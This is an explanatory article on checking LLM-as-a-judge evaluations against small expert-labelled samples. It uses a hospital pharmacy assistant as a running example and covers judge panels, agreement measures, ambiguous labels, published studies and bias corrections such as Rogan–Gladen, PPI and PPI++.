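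A majority vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues therefore tried a minority veto, in which an output fails if at least four of the 14 judges reject it. The veto caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback and still passed 95.5% of the valid feedback. After they repaired many missing verdicts, the estimated pass rates for the six labelled models differed from the true rates by at most 4.8 percentage points with the majority vote and 2.8 with the veto.

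The veto's small error is partly due to mistakes that cancel out. With 92.5% valid outputs, these rates give a pass rate of

0.925 × 0.955 + 0.075 × 0.691 = 0.935

which is only one point too high, even though the panel passes 69% of the invalid outputs. If a new model produced only 70% valid outputs, the same rates would give 87.6%, which is almost 18 points too high. Jain and colleagues also needed the expert labels to find that four was the best threshold. The hospital could not choose its own threshold from the judges' verdicts alone.

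They then tried to correct the pass rates directly. Their model assumes that each judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on every system:

judge's pass rate = g × sensitivity + (1 − g) × (1 − specificity)

where g is the system's true share of valid outputs. With 14 systems and 14 judges, software fitted 42 unknowns to 196 observed pass rates. Without labels, the largest error was 15.8 points, worse than a simple majority, because very different values can fit the same data. A pass rate of 97%, for example, fits a perfect judge and 97% valid outputs. It also fits 90% valid outputs and a judge that passes all of those and 70% of the rest.

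When the fit also used expert labels for one system's outputs, the correction was about as accurate as the best vote. With labels for five systems, the largest error averaged 1.2 points. Part of this improvement comes from how the error was measured, since only one labelled system was left to test on, and a single error tends to be smaller than the largest of six. Labelling five systems, each with roughly 900 to 1,200 pieces of feedback, also took about 200 hours. The hospital has 100 labels, so a simpler correction with one judge suits it better.

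### Sound uses of a panel

A panel is most useful for finding answers that an expert should read. In Kohli's MNLI data, about 250 of the majority's 280 errors were on disputed items, although 68% of all items were disputed. A hospital panel that read the protocols would probably disagree less often. If three judges disagreed on 300 of the 2,000 answers, the pharmacist could read 30 of those in three hours and look for a common cause, such as an ambiguous protocol or a criterion that the judges interpret differently. Jain and colleagues also suggest having experts focus their labeling on outputs that the judges disagree on.

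The pharmacist should keep these labels separate from the random sample, because disputed answers are harder than average and including them would make the judges seem less accurate than they are. The pharmacist also needs to read some answers on which all the judges agree. About a quarter of the invalid feedback in the study by Jain and colleagues went undetected by all 14 judges, so checking only disagreements would not have found it.

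A panel can also reduce the effect of one judge's favouritism. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company as a judge, treating its answers as correct. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, and some judges overrated models from their own company most. If one of three judges rated an assistant from its own family six points too high and the other two were unbiased, the average of the three pass rates would be two points too high. Leaving that judge out would remove the error entirely, which is why Vossler and colleagues don't let judges score models from their own family. The hospital should do the same if it is testing only one assistant. Averaging is more useful when the hospital is comparing assistants from several families and every available judge is related to one of them.

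## Checking the judge against a small sample labelled by experts

None of the tests so far can show how often the judge is right about the assistant's real answers. To measure that, the hospital needs an expert to label some of those answers. The pharmacist could label 100 by spending all ten hours on them, but would then have no time for the other checks suggested earlier, such as reading disputed answers. A colleague would have to do those checks, or the sample would have to be smaller.

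### Drawing and labelling the sample

The order of the steps matters, because several common mistakes come from making choices after seeing the results.

1. The hospital decides what would make the judge good enough. If it wants to hold back bad answers, it might require a sensitivity of at least 90% and a specificity of at least 70%. A team that sets this rule afterwards can easily talk itself into accepting whatever it got.
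2. The judge grades all 2,000 answers, and software draws 100 of them at random.
3. The pharmacist sees each question, the answer and the protocol, but not the judge's verdict, which could sway a close decision.
4. The pharmacist labels the answers in random order. If time runs out after 80, those 80 are still a random sample, whereas somebody who began with the short answers would have a sample of short answers.
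5. A second pharmacist labels 20 of the same answers without seeing the existing labels. This takes two hours of a colleague's time.
6. Only then does the hospital compare the labels with the judge's verdicts.

A simple random sample would include only about ten of the 200 answers about children's doses. To learn more about those, the hospital can draw 40 answers from that group and 60 from the other 1,800. Each labelled answer about a child then represents 200 ÷ 40 = 5 answers, and each of the others represents 1,800 ÷ 60 = 30. Suppose the pharmacist accepts 20 of the 40 and 48 of the 60. The plain average is 68%, but the correct estimate for all 2,000 answers is (20 × 5 + 48 × 30) ÷ 2,000 = 77%. The hospital can use any such plan as long as it knows each answer's chance of being drawn.

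### What 84% agreement can hide

Suppose the hospital draws a simple random sample, and the assistant does worse than in the earlier illustration:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist accepts | 66 | 4 | 70 |
| Pharmacist rejects | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

The judge and the pharmacist agree on 66 + 18 = 84 answers. The agreement expected by chance is 0.70 × 0.78 + 0.30 × 0.22 = 0.612, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.612) ÷ (1 − 0.612) = 0.59. Sensitivity is 66 ÷ 70 = 94%, and specificity is 18 ÷ 30 = 60%.

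The judge agrees with the experts on 84% of the answers, but it is wrong about two in five of the bad ones and only one in 18 of the good ones. Of the 78 answers it passes, 12 (15%) are unacceptable. If the same rates hold for all 2,000 answers, it passes about 240 bad ones.

A very different judge could also agree with the pharmacist 84 times, by failing all 30 unacceptable answers but passing only 54 of the 70 acceptable ones. That judge would protect patients much better, but it would annoy the nurses, who would lose almost a quarter of the acceptable answers. Its raw pass rate would be 54%, compared with 78% for the actual judge and 70% for the pharmacist.

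Reviewers can have high overall agreement but almost never agree about problems. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench consultations to Japanese health care. Two physicians independently reviewed the new grading criteria and agreed on 93.7% of 1,020. Nearly all of that agreement came from the 93.6% of criteria that both approved without objection. These figures imply that the physicians gave the same rating to only about one of the 65 criteria to which at least one of them objected.

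The hospital's own figures are also imprecise. The 95% interval is about 86% to 98% for sensitivity and 42% to 75% for specificity, which rests on only 30 answers. The judge's measured specificity is below the required 70%, but its true specificity could be above 70%. For the hospital to be confident of that, the judge would have had to mark at least 26 of the 30 answers as failing.

The natural next step is to study the 12 bad answers that the judge passed and rewrite the judge's prompt. The hospital then needs a new set of labelled answers for a fair test, because whoever rewrote the prompt had already seen these ones. A team that expects to revise its judge should therefore set aside part of the sample and look at it only once, at the end.

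### Choosing which answers to label

Even when labels are scarce, using them only where the judge seems most likely to be wrong can miss its other mistakes. Suppose the pharmacist reads only answers that the judge failed. According to the table, 18 of every 22 deserve to fail, so the judge looks right 82% of the time, but the pharmacist never sees the bad answers that it passed. Labelling only answers on which judges disagree would likewise miss the mistakes that all the judges share.

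Labelling equal numbers of passed and failed answers is better, but only with weights. At the error rates in the table, about 8 of 50 passed answers are unacceptable, and 41 of 50 failed ones. Counting these directly gives a specificity of 41 ÷ 49 = 84%, far above the true 60%. The judge passed 1,560 of the 2,000 answers and failed 440, so each labelled answer stands for 31.2 answers if the judge passed it and 8.8 if the judge failed it. With these weights,

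specificity = (41 × 8.8) ÷ (41 × 8.8 + 8 × 31.2) = 0.59

This estimate is only slightly more precise than one from a simple random sample, because it still depends on a few bad answers among those the judge passed.

Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, instead use other models to find a sample that is more typical than chance would make it. Suppose that the judge gives scores from 1 to 5, and that the hospital wants to know how strongly they correlate with the pharmacist's scores. The method works as follows:

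1. The judge and several other models score all 2,000 answers.
2. Software calculates the correlation between the judge and each of the other models over all the answers, and averages these. Say the result is 0.70.
3. Software draws 20 random samples of 100 answers and repeats the calculation within each. One sample might give 0.61 and another 0.78.
4. It keeps the sample whose result is closest to 0.70.
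5. The pharmacist scores that sample, and its correlation with the judge's scores is the estimate.

On 15 datasets and with four measures of correlation, this method reduced the average error by 18.7% compared with random samples. It also needed 32.5% fewer labels, so 100 labels would be as useful as about 148 random ones. Unell and colleagues estimated that this would save $1,041.67 in experts' fees for one medical dataset. The method beat random selection in 83.8% of comparisons on the size of the error, but in only 65.2% on whether a judge exceeded a fixed threshold.

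The method assumes that if the models agree to a typical degree on a sample, the judge and the expert will too. It does not help with mistakes that all the models share. Unell and colleagues accept a biased estimate in return for a smaller average error. They also tested correlations between scores, while the hospital has pass-or-fail verdicts and wants sensitivity and specificity. Once software has picked one sample out of 20, the hospital no longer knows each answer's chance of selection, which it needs to calculate the usual margins of error. A plain random sample seems the safer choice for the hospital, although a team that only wants to compare its judge's scores with an expert's could reasonably use Metric Match.

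### Agreement between experts as a yardstick

Whether 84% is good depends on how often two pharmacists would agree. Physicians who graded HealthBench responses disagreed in more than a fifth of cases. In the Japanese adaptation, two physicians independently judged whether a model's responses met the criteria and agreed on 75.6% of 911 decisions, with a kappa of 0.51.

These figures come from other tasks, so the hospital has a second pharmacist label 20 answers. Suppose the two pharmacists agree on 17, or 85%. The judge then seems to agree with the first pharmacist about as often as a colleague would, though with only 20 answers the 95% interval is 64% to 95%.

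A judge can agree with an expert more often than two experts agree with each other, although some papers treat agreement between experts as a ceiling. If the two pharmacists each mislabelled 8% of the answers, independently of each other, they would agree on 0.92² + 0.08² = 85% of them. A judge that made no mistakes would agree with each pharmacist on 92%.

The judge was more lenient than the pharmacist in 12 of their 16 disagreements. If two pharmacists were equally strict, each would be the more lenient one in about half of their disagreements. Replacing a second pharmacist with this judge would therefore raise the pass rate, even though both agree with the first pharmacist equally often.

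### Answers with more than one defensible label

Experts can disagree about a label without any of them making a mistake. Suppose a nurse leaves out a child's weight, and the assistant gives the correct dose per kilogram without asking for the weight. One pharmacist might accept this answer, another might reject it, and a third might find both labels reasonable.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of collecting labels: forced choice, where the rater has to pick one label, and response sets, where the rater marks every label that seems reasonable. In the paper's statistical model, a forced label depends on which labels the rater considers reasonable, on lapses of attention, and on how the rater chooses when more than one label fits. People and models may make that choice differently, and the usual comparison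 of their labels then counts the difference as the judge's error.

This can lead a developer to choose the wrong judge. In an invented example, 60 of 100 answers are clearly acceptable, 20 are clearly unacceptable, and 20 could reasonably get either label. When the pharmacist has to choose, they reject all 20 of the ambiguous answers out of caution.

| | 60 clearly acceptable | 20 clearly unacceptable | 20 with either label defensible | Agreement with forced labels | Defensible verdicts |
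|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Passes 57 | Fails 14 | Fails 20 | 91% | 91% |
| Judge B | Passes 59 | Fails 19 | Passes 20 | 78% | 98% |

Forced labels favour judge A by 13 percentage points. Yet A passes six clearly unacceptable answers, and B passes only one.

Guerdan and colleagues tested this with five commercial models that rated whether online comments were toxic. The judge they selected with the usual method performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for several reasonable ratings. That is the largest gap they report, and toxicity is far more open to interpretation than an infusion rate. The effect is probably small for most of the pharmacy's questions and larger for those that leave out important information.

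The hospital can fix this with little effort. For a pass-or-fail task, it can add a third option, "either", and tell the pharmacist to use it whenever both labels seem reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues show that this option captures the same information as a response set if raters always follow the instruction. On a scale from 1 to 5, the pharmacist would instead mark every reasonable score. Recording the reason in a few words also helps.

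The hospital can then calculate sensitivity and specificity using only the clear answers. If the pharmacist accepted 63 answers, rejected 27 and marked 10 as "either", the hospital should report a pass rate between 63% and 73%. If most of those 10 involved a missing weight, the pharmacists could narrow the range by agreeing on a rule for such questions and adding it to the judge's prompt.

### Results in medicine

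Many published checks involve very little expert work. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) examined 49 studies that used model judges in health care. Thirteen had no human evaluators, and the other 36 had a median of three. In 36 of the 49 studies, nobody had tested the judge for any bias. Twenty-seven used only judges from the GPT family, which may share gaps in knowledge with any GPT system they grade.

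The review also found that judges agreed more closely with experts on more structured tasks. Agreement ranged from 0.82 to 0.93 for clinical documentation, from 0.64 to 0.79 for semi-structured assessments, and from 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning. The studies used different measures of agreement, so the ranges support the general pattern better than any exact comparison.

For complex reasoning, experts agreed with one another no better than judges agreed with them. HealthBench measured agreement by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives both verdicts equal weight. Agreement was 0.572 to 0.706 between models and physicians, and 0.569 to 0.730 between physicians. On MedHELM, another medical benchmark, the correlation was 0.47 between a panel of models and clinicians, and 0.43 between clinicians. A low figure for a judge may therefore reflect either a task on which experts differ or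 a poor judge, and only the comparison between experts can help show which.

Zheng and colleagues ran a much larger check in ClinConsensus, the Chinese benchmark with 30 yes-or-no criteria per case. They trained a small judge, Qwen3-8B, on physicians' decisions about answers from 12 models, then tested it on 82,500 decisions about answers from 11 other models. Testing on different models guards against a judge that has only learned the habits of particular systems, which matters to any team that plans to replace the model behind its assistant.

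The 82,500 decisions are not fully independent, because they concern only 250 cases and 2,750 answers. If a judge misunderstands one case, it may get many of that case's 30 criteria wrong for all 11 models. Likewise, if the hospital used a rubric of ten criteria, the pharmacist's 100 answers would produce 1,000 decisions, but the margin of error should still be based on the 100 answers.

For the benchmark's main scores, Zheng and colleagues used GPT-5.1 instead of the trained judge. They had not trained GPT-5.1 on the physicians' labels, and it credited fewer criteria, so they consider its scores conservative. That choice is reasonable for ranking models, but a judge that is too strict makes an absolute pass rate inaccurate, just as one that is too lenient does.

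### Results in law

In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three models sit the qualifying examination for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. In the written part, each model drafted a judgment. The official examining committee and GPT-4o both graded the three judgments. GPT-4o's prompt included the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis. The pass mark was 50 out of 100.

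| Model that wrote the judgment | Total, committee | Total, GPT-4o | Use of legal provisions (out of 30), committee | Use of legal provisions, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

GPT-4o would have passed all three candidates with high marks, but the committee failed them all. GPT-4o's marks also didn't show how much weaker Bielik's judgment was, because they spanned only 5 points, compared with 29 for the committee's.

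GPT-4o and the committee differed almost entirely on the law. On language, which was worth 10 points, GPT-4o's marks were within one point of the committee's for the two larger models. For GPT-4.1's judgment, the use of legal provisions and the analysis of the facts together accounted for 50 of the 51 points between the two totals. The judgments looked professional and impressed the committee members until they read closely and found irrelevant case law and articles that do not exist. The study covers only three texts, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer judges may do better. But the study shows why a team should compare a judge with experts on each criterion, since a check limited to style would have missed the disagreement over the law.

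Judges did much better on the Thai bar examination, where the difficulty was low agreement among the human examiners. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three qualified examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 essays, using the question, the official grading regulation and the model answer. The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for several raters and for scores on a scale. Alpha was 0.36 among the examiners and 0.77 among three leading models.

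The models' higher agreement does not necessarily make them more reliable graders than the examiners. The entire difference came from the five answers to one question, on which the examiners' alpha was −0.34, or worse than chance. On the other ten essays, alpha was 0.75 for both groups. Some candidates had reached the right conclusion on that question without citing the decisive section of the code, and the regulation does not specify how to grade such answers. One examiner gave them 1 or 2 points out of 10, while the other two gave 6 to 8. Of the 26 models, 22 gave scores in or near the higher range, three gave scores between the two ranges, and only one came close to the strict examiner's scores, though not consistently.

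A hospital with only one pharmacist could draw the wrong conclusion about the judge. If the pharmacist were the strict one, the judge would look bad on these answers. Otherwise it would look excellent, and nobody would learn that another qualified pharmacist would disagree. Choosing the judge that best matches the average of several experts does not help, because that favours judges whose scores match the majority's view. With only 15 essays, the study cannot show how common such gaps in a rubric are, but it suggests that the experts should decide the missing rule and add it to the rubric.

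### Results in research assessment

Researchers have no protocol or statute that settles whether an experiment is worth doing. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. A model wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

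Labels that other experts would endorse were hard to get. Before the discussions, a researcher's preferences matched those of researchers outside the pair 53% of the time, barely better than chance, and afterwards they matched 49% of the time. Agreement rose only for preferences in which the researcher reported strong confidence, from 59% to 68%, and these made up less than a fifth of the total. A hospital should therefore not assume that two pharmacists who have discussed a case have reached the answer a third would give.

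For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs on which a researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers agree with these labels 77% of the time. A more common calculation gives 83%, but covers only 50 of the pairs. The models scored between about 41% and 60%, with Claude Fable 5 the highest, while guessing gives 50%. The margin of error was about ten points either way, so most of the other models were indistinguishable from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

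The models failed partly because, when two proposals answered the same prompt, they focused on how well each one addressed the research problem in the prompt. The rubric told graders not to focus on this. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs with different prompts. Its overall score of 60% would mean that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a prompt. Hiding the prompt raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

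A LessWrong reader of *TASTE* objected that neither side had a fair chance, since the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web. The published schedule allowed 150 minutes for 15 proposals, which fits the ten-minute estimate. More time might have changed both the labels and the models' scores, so the benchmark measures agreement with quick expert opinions. The pharmacist's six minutes per answer are less of a problem, because checking a dose against a protocol takes less thought than assessing a research plan.

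A judge's results can also depend heavily on its prompt. *SoundnessBench* (2026), which tests whether models can tell sound research ideas from unsound ones, reports that Llama 3.3 70B recognised every proposal that experts considered sound, but only 5.4% of the unsound ones. With a more aggressive prompt, it recognised 74.4% of the sound proposals and 55.6% of the unsound ones. Results also differ so much between tasks that accurate verdicts on infusion rates are weak evidence that the hospital's judge can assess advice on drug interactions. The pharmacist's labels should therefore cover both.

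## Correcting scores for the judge's errors

In the pharmacist's sample of 100 answers, the judge passed 78 and the pharmacist accepted only 70. The hospital can use the pharmacist's 100 labels to correct the judge's score instead of discarding it. Suppose the judge passed 1,600 of the 2,000 answers, or 80%, instead of the 78% assumed so far. The rate in a sample seldom matches the rate in the whole set exactly, and the corrections handle this gap in different ways.

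### Why the raw pass rate is biased

Let θ be the true share of acceptable answers, q₁ the judge's sensitivity and q₀ its specificity. As in the equation that Jain and colleagues used for their panel, the expected raw pass rate p adds up the good and the bad answers that the judge passes:

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀) = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀)

The bias is the share of bad answers that the judge passes minus the share of good answers that it fails:

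p − θ = (1 − θ)(1 − q₀) − θ(1 − q₁)

In the pharmacist's sample, q₁ was 0.943 and q₀ was 0.60. A judge with these error rates would give the following scores.

| True pass rate | Bad answers passed | Good answers failed | Raw pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20.0% | 2.9% | 67.1% |
| 70% | 12.0% | 4.0% | 78.0% |
| 87.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 87.5% |
| 95% | 2.0% | 5.4% | 91.6% |

The two kinds of mistake cancel when θ = (1 − q₀) ÷ (2 − q₀ − q₁) = 0.40 ÷ 0.457 = 0.875. The raw pass rate is too high for an assistant with θ below 0.875, because the judge has more bad answers to pass by mistake, and too low for one with θ above it.

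Grading more answers does not remove this bias. If the true pass rate is 70% but the judge passes 80% of 2,000 answers, the usual 95% margin of error is only 1.8 points, so the interval wrongly excludes the true rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026). The usual intervals around the judge's raw pass rate almost never contained the true rate θ, except at a few values of θ.

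### Rogan–Gladen

The first correction solves the equation for θ. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For the hospital,

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1) = (0.80 + 0.60 − 1) ÷ (0.60 + 0.943 − 1) = 0.40 ÷ 0.543 = 0.74

The judge would pass 40% of the answers even if they were all bad, and its pass rate rises by only 0.543 points for each point of true improvement. The formula subtracts the 40% and divides the result by 0.543, which also multiplies any error in p, q₀ or q₁ by 1 ÷ 0.543 = 1.84. The denominator, often written J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are random, so the correction becomes very unstable with a poor judge.

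With n judged answers, and with m₀ unacceptable and m₁ acceptable answers among the labels, the standard error is the square root of

[p(1 − p) ÷ n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀) ÷ m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁) ÷ m₁] ÷ J²

Here n is 2,000, m₀ is 30 and m₁ is 70. The three terms in the brackets are 0.00008, 0.00055 and 0.00042, which gives a 95% margin of 12 points. Nearly all of this margin comes from the last two terms, which measure uncertainty about the judge's error rates. If the hospital knew those rates exactly, the margin would be about 3 points.

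The specificity term is the largest because it rests on only 30 answers. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend choosing how many labels of each kind to collect, where possible. For a fairly accurate judge, the best ratio is roughly

m₀ ÷ m₁ = (1 ÷ p − 1) × √[(1 − q₀) ÷ (1 − q₁)] = 0.25 × √7 = 0.66

or 40 unacceptable answers and 60 acceptable ones. This would narrow the hospital's margin only from 11.7 points to 11.3. It would also be hard to arrange, because nobody knows which answers are unacceptable until the pharmacist has read them. Finding 40 would take about 133 answers.

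### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), a method from 2023, does not need the sensitivity and specificity. It measures how far the judge's pass rate was from the pharmacist's in the sample and subtracts that difference from the raw pass rate. The judge wrongly passed 12 answers and wrongly failed 4, so its pass rate was 8 points too high:

θ = 80% − (78% − 70%) = 72%

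If the labels come from a random sample of the answers, this estimate is unbiased whatever mistakes the judge makes.

Its precision depends on how often the judge and the pharmacist disagree. Count each wrong pass as +1, each wrong fail as −1 and each agreement as 0. These errors have a mean of 0.08 and a variance of 0.16 − 0.08² = 0.154, and the margin is

1.96 × √(0.154 ÷ 100 + 0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 2,000) = 0.079

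or about 8 points. If the hospital ignored the judge and used only the pharmacist's labels, the variance would be 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21 and the margin 9 points.

PPI can also be less precise than the labels alone. If the assistant improved to 90%, the variance of the labels would fall to 0.09, but the variance of this judge's errors would be about 0.091, so the judge's grades would add slightly more noise than they removed.

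### Giving the judge a weight

A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by giving the judge a weight λ:

θ = pharmacist's pass rate in the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate overall − judge's pass rate in the sample)

With λ = 0 the estimate is the pharmacist's rate alone, and with λ = 1 it is the ordinary PPI estimate. The judge passed 80% of all the answers but 78% of those in the sample, which suggests that the sample was slightly worse than the whole set. PPI++ therefore raises the pharmacist's 70%, but by less than this two-point difference because the judge is unreliable.

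The weight that gives the most precise estimate is the covariance between the two sets of verdicts, divided by the variance of the judge's verdicts and multiplied by n ÷ (n + m), where m is the number of labels. In the sample, 66% of the answers passed in both sets, so the covariance is 0.66 − 0.70 × 0.78 = 0.114, and the variance is 0.78 × 0.22 = 0.172. The weight is 0.63, and the estimate is 70% + 0.63 × 2 = 71.3%, with a margin of 7.3 points.

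An easier calculation gives almost the same figure. The pharmacist accepted 66 of the 78 answers that the judge passed (84.6%) and 4 of the 22 that it failed (18.2%). If these shares hold for all 2,000 answers, about 1,354 of the 1,600 passed answers and 73 of the 400 failed ones are acceptable, which is again 71.3% of the total. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, show that the two calculations are equivalent in large samples for pass-or-fail verdicts.

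### What the judge adds

The table compares the methods. The last column shows how many labels would give the same margin without a judge.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin | Equivalent number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist's labels alone | 70% | ± 9.0 points | 100 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 74% | ± 11.7 points | 59 |
| PPI | 72% | ± 7.9 points | 130 |
| PPI++ | 71% | ± 7.3 points | 152 |

All four estimates agree within their margins, and all are well below the raw 80%. But the judge adds little precision. At best, its 2,000 grades help as much as 52 more labels, which would take the pharmacist about five hours. With Rogan–Gladen, the hospital would do better to use the labels alone, because the correction loses more precision than the judge's grades add.

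Chen and colleagues proved that in large samples Rogan–Gladen is less precise than PPI unless the judge is perfect, and that no standard method is more precise than PPI++ without further assumptions. They also tested the corrections on Chatbot Arena votes, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and 41 to 49 human labels for each pair of models. The 90% intervals for the win rate were 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen, 35 to 44 with PPI and 27 to 30 with PPI++. By the usual formula, the human labels alone would give intervals of 23 to 26 points, so the judges seem to have added no precision.

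Lee and colleagues worked out when Rogan–Gladen is more precise than the labels alone, given unlimited judge grades. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to exceed about 85%. When both are 90%, the method helps only for systems with a true pass rate between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

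### How many labels a judge can save

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for planning. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the expert's, m the number of labels and N the total number of answers, then with PPI++ the labels are worth

m ÷ [1 − ρ²(1 − m ÷ N)]

labels without a judge. In the pharmacist's sample ρ² is 0.36, which gives 100 ÷ (1 − 0.36 × 0.95) = 152. Even with a million graded answers, the result would be only about 156. In simulations, Arawjo found useful gains once ρ² reached about 0.4, which corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.6, and hardly any below 0.2. The hospital's judge, with a kappa of 0.59, is near the point where a correction starts to be worth the trouble.

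The savings in human labels were similar in a published application. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimated how many of a shopping search engine's top four results were relevant, using 30 queries labelled by people and 60,000 judged by Claude 3 Sonnet. Adding the judge's grades reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, which would otherwise have taken about 48 labelled queries. About 3,000 judged queries would have done nearly as well as 60,000. In a live search system, combining 100 labels with 8,400 judge grades identified the best of three versions, and a later test on customers confirmed the result. The judge's raw scores were too high for all three versions and could not show which was best.

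In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the system under test, no method of removing the judge's bias can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. In their experiments, the reduction was even smaller.

An example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose the assistant gets 90 of 100 answers right and the judge grades 90 of 100 correctly. The most informative judge with that accuracy fails all 10 bad answers but also 10 good ones, so half of the answers it fails are acceptable. Its ρ² is 0.44, so each label used with the judge is worth at most 1 ÷ (1 − 0.44) = 1.8 labels used alone. If the assistant improves and the judge's accuracy stays equal to the assistant's, this figure rises towards 2 but never reaches it.

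The limit does not yet apply to the hospital, whose judge grades about 84% of answers correctly while the assistant gets about 70% right. A judge that is given the correct protocol can be more accurate than an assistant that has to find it. But if the assistant's pass rate rose above about 91%, this judge would be less accurate than the assistant. At a pass rate of 95%, the judge's ρ² would be 0.18, and 100 labels combined with its scores would give about the same precision as 121 labels alone. The judge therefore saves the least labeling work on the best systems, which a hospital is most likely to use.

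### High agreement and small samples

A judge that agrees well with experts may still need correction. Arawjo tested this with 860 student essays on four topics. Trained raters had scored the topics about equally (p = 0.47). On a sample of 30 essays per topic, the average score of six model judges had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with the raters, which researchers usually call substantial agreement. But a standard test on the judges' scores found a significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), because the judges had overrated essays on one topic and slightly underrated those on another. When Arawjo corrected the scores using the raters' labels for the 30 essays per topic, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). The corrected analysis produced a false finding in 3.7% of 300 repetitions with different labelled essays.

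Arawjo's software, evalstats, applies such corrections automatically. It does not report corrected results with fewer than 15 labels, and Arawjo advises at least 30 for each system or group in a comparison. These are minimums for a trustworthy margin of error, which may still be wide. With 30 labels and a true pass rate near 70%, the hospital's margin would be about 13 points even with PPI++.

Small samples can also make a judge look perfect. If the judge and the pharmacist agreed on all 30 answers, PPI would make no correction and treat the judge's grades as if the pharmacist had given them. Arawjo suggests adding two invented disagreements, one in each direction, before calculating the margin. These leave the estimated bias at zero but widen the margin to allow for mistakes the sample missed. The correction will also be too small if somebody has used the same labels to improve the judge's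 prompt.

### Using old labels on a new system

A hospital that updates its assistant every month would like to use the same 100 labels each time. Whether it can depends on the method. Suppose an update goes badly and the true pass rate falls from 70% to 50%, while the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The judge now passes 67% of the answers. With the old labels, the methods would give these results on average:

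| Method | Estimate with the old labels | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 70% | +20 points |
| PPI++ | 63% | +13 points |
| PPI | 59% | +9 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 50% | 0 |

PPI subtracts the same 8 points as before, but the judge's score is now 17 points too high because there are more bad answers for the judge to pass by mistake. PPI++ assumes that 84.6% of the answers the judge passes are acceptable, which was true only of the old version. Rogan–Gladen did worst on the original 2,000 answers, but it is the one method that remains correct here, because it uses only the rates at which the judge errs on good and bad answers and not the proportions of each. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations and recommend Rogan–Gladen for this reason.

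That advantage disappears if the judge's error rates also change, which can happen even if the judge stays the same. Suppose that 20 of the 30 bad answers in the sample were routine ones, of which the judge caught 15, and 10 concerned children, of which it caught 3. The overall specificity was 18 ÷ 30 = 0.60. Next month, wards ask more about children, and two thirds of the bad answers concern them, so the specificity falls to 0.45. If the true pass rate is still 70%, the judge passes 82.5% of the answers. With the old labels, PPI gives 74.5% and Rogan–Gladen gives 78%. Both are too high, and Rogan–Gladen is further off because it magnifies the error.

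A new random sample solves both problems. PPI then needs no assumption about how the judge's errors vary between topics, because the sample contains the topics in roughly the right proportions.

### When a correction reverses two systems

A comparison between two assistants can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a new version of the assistant is better than the old one, 75% against 70%. The new version puts each dose on a separate line, so the judge catches more of its wrong doses but also misreads a few right ones. The judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90 on the new version. The hospital has labels only for the old version.

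| | Old version | New version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 70% | 75% | +5 points |
| Raw pass rate | 78% | 70% | −8 points |
| PPI with the old version's labels | 70% | 62% | −8 points |
| Rogan–Gladen with the old version's labels | 70% | 55% | −15 points |
| Either method with labels for each version | 70% | 75% | +5 points |

The raw scores put the versions in the wrong order, and applying the same correction to both cannot fix it. PPI subtracts the same number from both scores, so the difference between them stays the same. Rogan–Gladen divides the difference by J, here 0.543, which enlarges it and makes the wrong conclusion look stronger.

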